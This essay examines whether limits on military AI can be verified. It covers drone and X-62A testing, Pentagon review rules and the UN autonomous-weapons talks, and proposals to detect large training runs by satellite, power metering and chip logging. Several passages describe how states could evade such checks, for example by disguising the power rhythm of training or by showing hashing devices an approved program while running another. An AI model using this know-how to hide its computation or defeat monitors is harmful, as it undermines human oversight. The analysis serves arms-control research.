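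In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the safety pilots did not have to take over during the fights. DARPA did not announce the fights until April 2024, and officials declined to say which side had won. The following month Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while software controlled it. DARPA has since started another programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, on combat between several aircraft at longer distances.

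The Air Force had announced the first AI-controlled flights of the X-62A early in 2023, and anyone near Edwards could have watched two fighters turning around each other, so the seven months do not show that the flights were invisible. But F-16s regularly practise dogfights, and observers could not have told from the sight of one that software was flying one of the aircraft. The outside world learned that from DARPA, and it still does not know how well the software fought.

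### What the American rules require

The main American rules on testing such weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve most weapons with an autonomous mode before formal development starts, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need this review. Some defensive systems under human supervision, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles, are also exempt.

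Developers have to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. The directive does not set a minimum number of flights.

The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data, so that they can correct mistakes or keep up with an enemy. But testers must also check that changes made after the first operational tests have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". A large change may require another operational test of the whole system, and a substantially different algorithm or set of targets requires a new senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

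Outsiders can read these rules but cannot see how the Pentagon applies them. Officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials also told GAO, the congressional auditor, that some weapons and other projects did not closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidance, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

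The rules were also under revision in 2026. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the existing review a legal requirement and specify what tests have to show, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

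### How much flying is still needed

Supporters of simulation can point out that physical trials are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle with probability p on each flight, and that the flights are independent. The chance of seeing no such mistake in n flights is:

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes mistakes on fewer than 10 per cent of flights, a tester needs 29 flights without a mistake, because a system with a 10 per cent error rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of managing that. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 flights, and below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes, because the earlier flights tested a different system. A programme that updates its software every few weeks cannot repeat thousands of live trials each time, but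 a simulator can run them overnight.

Simulation also lets developers try situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Each real flight improves the simulator, so later versions may need less flying. On this view, field trials are becoming a short final check.

The case for continued trials is that a simulator contains only what its makers thought to put in it. A million perfect virtual flights do not prepare the software for a kind of decoy that nobody modelled. Hobbs and colleagues describe how developers find these omissions by trying the software on a real machine, seeing it fail, adding the missing element to the simulator and training again. Failed flights are often the most useful. Swift's collisions fit this pattern, since its training had not included another drone on the track. In war, the enemy deliberately looks for situations that the developers left out.

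Hobbs and colleagues also describe a "trust gap", in which nobody trusts the software enough to run the tests that would earn trust. This is a serious problem for spacecraft operators because a single mistake can end a mission. It is much less of a problem for an army using cheap, single-use drones, because the army can test the software in flight and replace any drone that crashes.

Judging by Swift and the X-62A, most of the learning now happens in simulation, but real flights are still needed. Nuclear weapons designers also check their computer codes against physical tests. Their most valuable data come from full explosions, while Swift's simulator needed only a small amount of flying on an indoor track.

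How much testing a developer needs also depends on which mistakes are acceptable. Meeting the directive's demanding standard for a weapon used near civilians could require a long series of trials with real vehicles, decoys and jamming. A government that accepts one wrong target in ten could stop after a few dozen flights. It could also skip the test range and try the drone at the front, against enemy targets and countermeasures. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as well known that battlefield technology in Ukraine has outpaced military procedures. That gives armies at war a strong reason to shorten their tests.

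A control on field trials would therefore only partly meet the first condition for a remotely verified control. Developers of a vehicle-hunting drone need to fly it, and careful developers need to fly it a lot. But they do not need any single test as large and distinctive as a nuclear explosion, and they can divide the work into many small flights that look like ordinary training.

### Why trained software has no outward mark

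Trained software is a list of numbers in a computer's memory. Swift's control network takes in 31 numbers that describe the drone's situation, passes them through two layers of 128 units each and puts out four commands. The number of trained values it needs is:

(31 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 4 + 4) = 21,124

At four bytes each, the parameters fill about 84 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Hobbs and colleagues report that control networks of this type usually have two to six layers of 32 to 512 units. The largest of these would fill about 5 megabytes. A network that recognises vehicles can be much bigger, but it still has to run on the drone's own computer.

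A file of this size costs almost nothing to copy, and every copy works as well as the original. If the complete software took up 100 megabytes, a link of 10 megabits per second would transfer it in 80 seconds, and someone could carry it across a border on a memory card. A state that obtained the file would need only drones with similar hardware to use it, whereas with a nuclear warhead design it would still have to find the plutonium and build the bomb.

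Loading the file does not change the drone's shape, weight or heat. Arms inspectors have dealt with identical-looking weapons before. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Inspectors could still tell them apart with a radiation detector, because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. A drone's software gives off nothing comparable.

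Access to the file itself would give inspectors only limited help. An expert can read the instructions in an ordinary program, but the trained part of a network contains only numbers, with no labels to show whether they are used to select targets. Researchers are developing methods to explain what the numbers do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Inspectors could run the software on test pictures, but they would learn only how it responds in the situations they tried.

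The same software may also support more than one way of operating. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator must still approve each attack. The drones could count as autonomous by some measures, but the company's design and procedures leave the decision to a human. If approval is only a step in the software, an update could remove it in minutes.

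## Which controls the missing signature rules out

No foreign sensor would record a software update that turned a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. That is a serious problem for a treaty, but it does not make every limit on military AI impossible to verify.

### The argument, premise by premise

Take the small drone that finds and attacks vehicles, and consider only the work its developers do indoors: training, simulated trials and bench tests.

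1. A control on testing can hold back a weapon, with outsiders checking it from a distance, only if it meets the five conditions that the nuclear record suggests.
2. Developers need the indoor work, because without training there is no weapon. The first condition holds, and a ban that other states could enforce would restrain developers a great deal.
3. The work sends no usable signal across a border. Computers give off faint electromagnetic radiation, but picking it up takes a sensor close to the machine. The second condition fails.
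4. An observer who somehow learned that a company was training software would still not know what kind. A network that recognises tanks trains on the same computers, by the same methods, as one that recognises delivery vans. The third condition fails.
5. Hidden tests teach developers most of what they want to know. A nuclear tester who hides an explosion by making it smaller learns less from it, but a simulated flight is just as informative when nobody knows about it. The fourth condition fails.
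6. What other states see first is a field trial, a delivery or an attack, and by then the developers have finished most of the learning. The fifth condition fails, or holds only by luck.

It follows that states cannot verify from a distance any control that a developer can break through software work alone.

This conclusion does not cover inspections inside laboratories, or field trials, which usually take place outdoors. It may not cover the largest general-purpose models either, because of the size of their data centres. It also leaves open whether a ban that nobody can verify is still worth having.

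Espionage could be an exception to the third premise. A government might break into a developer's network or recruit one of its engineers, and discover a secret programme without inspectors. But it cannot count on such access, and may lose it by showing others what it found. Other governments also have to take such intelligence on trust, as with the American claims about Lop Nur.

### Five controls that fail

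The missing signature most clearly rules out a remotely verified ban on developing or testing an AI capability. If states agreed never to develop software that selects people as targets, a developer could break the agreement on one workstation, and the other parties would have no record to argue about. The missing signature would also hurt honest states. If China did not test at Lop Nur, it could probably clear itself by releasing its seismic data, but an honest state accused of writing forbidden software has nothing similar to release, because opening one computer to inspection would not show what is on the others.

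A threshold that permits small tests and forbids large ones also fails. The 1974 treaty's limit relied on yield, which seismologists can estimate from abroad, but software tests have no yield. A treaty could cap the number of simulated flights, but an engineer with a better simulator needs fewer of them. It could cap the share of vehicles that the software recognises correctly, but that score depends on which pictures the testers choose. Both numbers are also recorded only on the developer's computers. The closest equivalent to yield is the amount of computation used in training, which might be visible to outsiders only for the largest models.

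The 1996 test-ban treaty partly freezes warhead design. A freeze on AI-enabled weapons would not hold in the same way, because developers can improve the software at any time without outsiders noticing. It would also be hard to define, because software that gets better at recognising ambulances, and so at sparing them, probably also gets better at recognising army trucks. A strict freeze would forbid correcting a fault that makes a drone attack the wrong vehicle, but an exception for repairs would let almost any improvement through.

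States would also lose the early warning that a first successful nuclear test can give. A drone's software improves over many versions, and the first version that works well does so in a simulator. A later field trial might give some warning, but observers could not tell whether it was the first success.

The fifth control, lasting assurance from a single inspection, fails for a different reason, and would fail even with inspectors on site. An inspection gives assurance for roughly as long as a state would need to cheat afterwards. Building more missiles or a new enrichment plant takes months or years, so an annual visit can be useful. But Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could simply update its software once the inspectors had left. If the update takes ten minutes, the inspection gives only that much assurance unless something stays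 behind to monitor the machine.

### What inspectors would have to see

Lamberth and Scharre, two defence analysts, describe four ways to verify limits on military AI without a test signature. States could accept intrusive inspections, limit the visible physical features of weapons, make rules about behaviour that others can observe, or limit computing hardware.

Inspections involve a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted by Lamberth and Scharre, described for arms control generally. One side needs transparency to be sure that the other is complying, but the same transparency may reveal weaknesses that the first side could exploit in an arms race or a war. The trade-off is severe for a vehicle-hunting drone, because an inspector who can run its software on test pictures can find out which camouflage defeats it, and that information would be valuable to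 an enemy. Counting the drones in a warehouse reveals much less, but it does not show what their software does.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, tried to reduce this exposure. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's software, because a forbidden program could be hidden in any part they skipped. Mittelsteadt starts from the idea that a drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release, and that verifying a treaty may only require knowing who can give orders to one of them.

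Suppose that the rule is that a human must authorise every use of force. The inspection would go as follows:

1. The parties divide the drone into zones. Weapon release becomes a "verification zone", which inspectors may examine. Sensitive parts, including the operating system, become "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.
2. Inspectors read the weapon-release software and trace where its orders can come from. If a quarantine zone can send it an order to fire, they cannot certify the drone. If such orders can come only from a part they have examined and traced to a human operator, they can.
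3. To make the tracing easier, designers send all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts them only from approved sources. A checkpoint might let navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but block it from sending the order to fire. Designers could also leave out the wiring between two zones altogether.

The scheme requires weapons designed for it. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate, that a checkpoint may slow the weapon down, and that showing rivals any of the code makes it easier to attack. A checkpoint can show that a firing order came from the operator's controls, but not whether the operator looked at the target. A drone that chose every target itself and gave a soldier two seconds to press a button could pass the inspection.

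Inspectors could start with a quicker check for AI chips, processors built for the calculations that trained networks use. If the weapon-release subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt considers this check crude, because an ordinary processor can also run trained software and may be fast enough in a small drone. Swift's control network needs only about two million multiplications a second, which a phone's processor can easily handle. Recognising vehicles in video takes far more computation. The chip check is therefore more useful for large, expensive aircraft than for cheap drones that an army might build by the thousand.

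### Keeping watch after the inspectors leave

To deal with software updates, Mittelsteadt proposes leaving behind a record or a sensor. The record is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns the Book of Genesis, 39,808 words in the King James Version, into 64 characters. Changing one comma would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Inspectors could hash the approved software, keep the 64 characters instead of a copy of the code, and repeat the calculation on a later visit. If the two strings differ, somebody has changed the software.

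A cheater could not practically find a second program with the same hash, because SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, a number with 78 digits. Deceiving the device that calculates the hash would be easier. A drone could run one program while storing the approved one for the device to read. A changed hash also does not show what changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would change the hash, just as removing the human operator would. Hashing only the verification zone would help, because developers could then update the vehicle-recognition software every week without setting off an alarm.

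A second technique, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could keep the scrambled version and compare it with the one they find at the next inspection. Mittelsteadt reported that, according to DARPA, the best methods then available took only about a day to undo.

The sensor would be fixed to the drone and measure the faint radiation from the drone's electronics, known as Van Eck radiation, which changes with the instructions the processor is carrying out. It would first learn the normal patterns and then report any others, without needing to read the code. In research funded by DARPA, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But chips' emissions change as they age, and radar, power lines and jammers interfere with the measurement, so a sensor that works in a laboratory might raise constant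 false alarms at the front. Lamberth and Scharre also see a danger in any kind of continuous monitoring. If an army updated its software for ordinary reasons on the eve of a war, the update could trigger an alarm that others took as proof of a violation. They suggest that designers could instead fix the permitted functions in hardware, for example in memory that nobody can rewrite, though this would also prevent useful corrections.

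None of these methods covers a drone that the inspectors never see. If a state had altered one drone in 20, inspectors choosing at random would have to check 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Checking 59 would be manageable if the state had declared all its drones and could not restore the approved software before the visit, but neither is a safe assumption for a weapon that fits in the boot of a car. Inspectors could more plausibly find and check every aircraft in a fleet of a few dozen large ones at known bases.

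### Limits on visible features, behaviour and hardware

The second route avoids looking at software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments that fear swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all armed small drones, including those that humans pilot. Size, weight, range and payload are easier to observe than software and slower to change. Cold War treaties similarly limited or banned whole classes of missiles, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check.

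A size limit would require states to give up weapons they don't object to in order to control the ones they do. Armies that rely on piloted attack drones are unlikely to accept this. The limit would also be difficult to enforce for small drones, since a civilian camera drone becomes a weapon once somebody attaches an explosive charge. It makes more sense for ships and large aircraft, which are harder to hide and convert.

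Rules on behaviour leave developers free to use any software. States might agree how close an uncrewed warship may come to another vessel, or how it must signal before using force. A captain could then see a violation without access to the other ship's code. Such rules cannot cover functions that outsiders cannot see, such as the use of AI in nuclear command. An update can also change a machine's behaviour overnight, so past compliance is weak evidence of future compliance. Other states discover a violation only after it has happened.

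Accidents are a particular risk for such rules. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Lamberth and Scharre use the case to show that rules are fragile when a state can break them by accident. Trained software sometimes fails in ways its makers did not foresee, and a rival would have little way to tell such a failure from an order.

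The remaining option is to limit the supply of advanced chips or access to large numbers of them. Chips are physical objects, and a few countries control important steps in making them. Such a limit could work even if some chips got through, because training a leading model takes thousands. It would have much less effect once a model exists, since anyone can copy the file and running the model takes far less computation than training it. It would also do little to stop the development of drones that hunt vehicles, because their networks can be trained in an office.

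### Why AI belongs with the hardest cases

Two political scientists have tested how far a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. They compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and rated each on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer monitoring when military and civilian uses look alike, and that monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is in use everywhere. This builds on the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, which is likely to be worst for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used.

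Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies gave 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970; satellites before 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles to verification |
| High | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
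| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range rockets before 1970 | Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; satellites from 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Long-range rockets show the effect of distinguishability most clearly. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Reconnaissance satellites had also improved, but the study gives more weight to the rockets having become easier to tell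 apart.

Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Armies and businesses were coming to depend on satellites, and spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

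Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, since one enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. But states accepted inspections because nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets about reactors, but they did not expect a reactor visit to reveal anything about their tanks.

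The 24 technologies did not include AI because the researchers left out technologies that only improve other weapons. In their conclusion, they predict that AI will fall into the worst category, because military software will look like civilian software from outside and states will refuse inspection of algorithms that they also use in many other systems. They call the resulting obstacles to international control insurmountable.

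That claim is stronger than the study's evidence supports. The worst category contains only five cases, and states may have refused to limit drones and cyber weapons because they found them so useful. "AI" is also too broad a category for a single grade. An uncrewed warship with missile launchers is easy to distinguish from a cargo vessel, whatever software it runs. But the prediction is hard to dispute for small attack drones, because drones since 2006 are already among the five cases and trained software makes them harder to tell apart. The study recommends regulating how states use such technologies rather than what they possess, and accepting that others can respond only after a violation.

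### Bans on other weapons without a test signature

Treaties ban nerve gas, disease agents and blinding lasers, even though developing them produces no signal like the seismic waves of a nuclear test. If those bans work, the missing signature might matter less than argued.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors can visit chemical plants and look for physical evidence, such as stocks of agent, its ingredients and the equipment that makes it. Producing a militarily useful quantity takes time, as does destroying it, and the United States did not finish destroying its declared stockpile until 2023. Inspectors looking for forbidden software would have no stockpile to measure, and a violator could delete the evidence in seconds and restore it from a copy later. The convention is a precedent for inspecting military AI, but the findings of an AI inspection could go out of date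 much sooner.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts, who lacked the evidence to settle the question, disagreed for years about whether to believe them. A ban on AI development would probably follow this precedent more closely than any other, because many industries use biotechnology and AI, and peaceful and military research look similar in both fields.

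States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them, and the ban has no verification. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. An AI treaty could copy the wording and ban, for instance, software specifically designed to attack civilians. But Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control generally works best for weapons that are not especially valuable, and blinding lasers offered armies little. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet states have kept them because they are so useful. Many armed forces expect AI to be decisive, so the laser ban is an encouraging example only for uses of AI they can do without.

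Compliance in war also depends on noticing violations. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, a political scientist who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that compliance depended mainly on reciprocity. Each side held back as long as the other did, and treaties helped mainly by making clear what holding back meant. Soldiers know when an enemy uses gas, and doctors would recognise a wave of laser injuries to the eye, but an army under drone attack may never find out whether a human or the software chose the targets. It therefore cannot easily threaten to retaliate in kind, and it may retaliate for a violation that never happened.

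The three bans show that states can prohibit a weapon that has no test signature, but not that anyone can verify such a ban from a distance. The lack of verification let a major power cheat on the biological weapons ban for about two decades.

### The United Nations talks

International talks on autonomous weapons have focused on how armed forces may use them. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the blinding-laser ban. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

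The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It prohibits using weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should review the legality of each new weapon, test it under realistic conditions and review it again after significant changes to how it selects targets. The draft encourages states to exchange information about legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. It has no inspections, no monitoring body and no procedure for one state to challenge another. The nuclear treaties aim to prevent testing, whereas this draft treats testing as a duty and leaves each state to check its own tests.

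Later drafts followed, and in August the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states not to weaken the description of the weapons (ICRC, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries supported it. The following week the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to delegates preparing for the treaty's review conference. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he lists a description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but does not mention verification.

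Delegates at the same meeting disagreed about the next step. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and said that each state should decide how it keeps weapons under human control. That position would make verification impossible even with perfect access, because inspectors need a common standard for judging weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

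The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article that openly favours a treaty. A clear majority had first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Because the convention works by consensus, supporters kept weakening the text to win over the two governments. At about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

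States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they have not yet decided its content or legal force. Løvold points out that any one state can block a binding text. Until states agree on what to prohibit, there is no violation for inspectors or satellites to detect.

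## Whether large training runs provide a replacement signal

Training the largest general-purpose models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a town, and cooling equipment that usually stands outdoors. It is the only indoor stage of AI development that leaves a trace a foreign satellite could photograph.

Many proposals for verifying AI treaties therefore focus on large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, treats this as second best. Ideally a treaty would ban dangerous AI itself, but nobody yet understands the dangers well enough for such a ban to work, so large training runs serve as a proxy.

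### The chips and power for one run

Treaty proposals usually measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Those four would prohibit runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations, and some would require monitoring or a licence for smaller runs, down to 10^22.

Take a run of 10^26 operations that has to finish in 90 days. The number of chips it needs is:

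N = C / (t × p × u)

C is the number of operations, and t is the time, 7.78 million seconds. p is the chip's rated speed, here the 989 trillion operations a second of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing others. u is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, assumed here to be 40 per cent because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. With these values, the run needs about 32,500 chips.

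*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives a power rating of about 1.28 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the surrounding server. That makes 42 megawatts for the servers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group's guide to how it tracks data centres, assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 per cent. The whole site would need 50 to 58 megawatts, the average consumption of more than 40,000 American households.

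The racing drone Swift learned to fly in 50 minutes on one workstation. If its graphics card had performed 40 trillion operations a second throughout, a generous assumption, the total would be 1.2 × 10^17 operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per trained value per step, gives only 1.3 × 10^13 for Swift's 21,124 values and 100 million steps. The large run is therefore nine to thirteen orders of magnitude bigger.

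Swift did not have to recognise vehicles, so it is fairer to assume that the developers of a vehicle-hunting drone use a server with eight H100s for a month.

| | Large general-purpose model | One server for a month | Swift's control network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 8 × 10^21 | At most about 10^17 |
| Time | 90 days | 30 days | 50 minutes |
| Chips | 32,500 H100s | 8 H100s | One consumer graphics card |
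| Power | 50 to 58 megawatts | About 10 kilowatts, plus cooling | Probably under 1 kilowatt |

Even the month of training on the server uses fewer than 10^22 operations, the lowest threshold in any of the proposals. A treaty with a limit low enough to cover the drone's developers would also have to monitor universities and small companies that own a single server.

### What satellites show

Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It estimates the power of the computing equipment from the cooling:

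IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, but Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

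The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the start of land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and coloured smears on the satellite image showed that its fans were turning. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing speed of 81,000 H100s. If its Huawei chips performed like H100s in training, the site could finish the 10^26 run in about 36 days.

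Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can identify data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

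A site with 32,500 chips is well above the detection limit unless its owner hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to mask a 30-megawatt data centre. A treaty could make hiding a data centre a violation in itself. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) identifies seven clauses in past arms control treaties that prohibit concealment, all in agreements between two states.

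The larger difficulty is that satellites show a building and its heat, but not what the computers are doing. Training a model uses the same kinds of chips as serving it (running the finished model to answer users' requests). Satellites cannot show who the customer is either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's chips, power and cost, but marks its identification of the user as "speculative".

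A training run can also be a small part of a site's work. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, as having the computing speed of just over a million H100s. The 10^26 run would take about three days on the whole site, or 90 days on 3 per cent of it. Satellite images would be unlikely to show either.

### What a power meter adds

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Power use falls by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange. Serving a model normally produces no such regular pattern, because requests from users arrive irregularly.

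Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They could distinguish training from serving and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Inspectors would rarely get that close to a chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a meter on the supply to a whole facility. In their simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of openly conducted training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

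They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. The strongest version of this method hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected 87 per cent of runs within a day. In a small real training experiment, the method nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

These results are promising for a method that does not require inspectors to trust the operator. But the facility data were simulated, and some other computing jobs draw power in a similar rhythm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the fluctuations. The meter has to be on site, so the host government has to agree to it. Even a perfect reading would show only that someone was training a model, not whether the model was for civilian or military use.

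Electricity companies could help find undeclared sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and used the differences to look for cannabis growers who were stealing power. Their sites were about the same size as a 16-chip cluster, and the company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. This is good evidence that a government could find hidden computers on its own territory. The method is less useful between rivals, because a cheating government would control the data from its own grid.

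### Nuclear inspections and records kept by chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have verified test bans, missile limits and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors failed. Before 1991, for example, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in buildings next door.

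For AI, Baker considered rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Each chip would keep a log of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the owner had declared them and that the logging mechanism was intact, then use the logs to see whether the owner had followed the rules. One of Baker's example rules would require large models in autonomous weapons to be trained in ways that make them less likely to misbehave unexpectedly.

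Baker expressed "qualified optimism". States would first have to develop inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable cost, and set up a limited system that they could later expand. The remaining problems would then be similar to ones they have managed with nuclear weapons. But Baker found no obvious AI equivalent of environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for the distinctive uranium particles that enrichment plants release.

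Later proposals add more ways to check declared sites. With attestation, a chip produces a cryptographic statement about how it has been used, and others can check the statement without seeing the model or its data. Rivals may not trust each other's chips to report accurately, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that pass between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Baker co-wrote, combines six layers of verification, with measures such as power measurements, security cameras, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites.

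All these methods work best on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus less on hidden chips than on known ones, although finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as the necessary computation shrinks. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 30 clusters of the size in the example. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

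### Better monitoring and better spying

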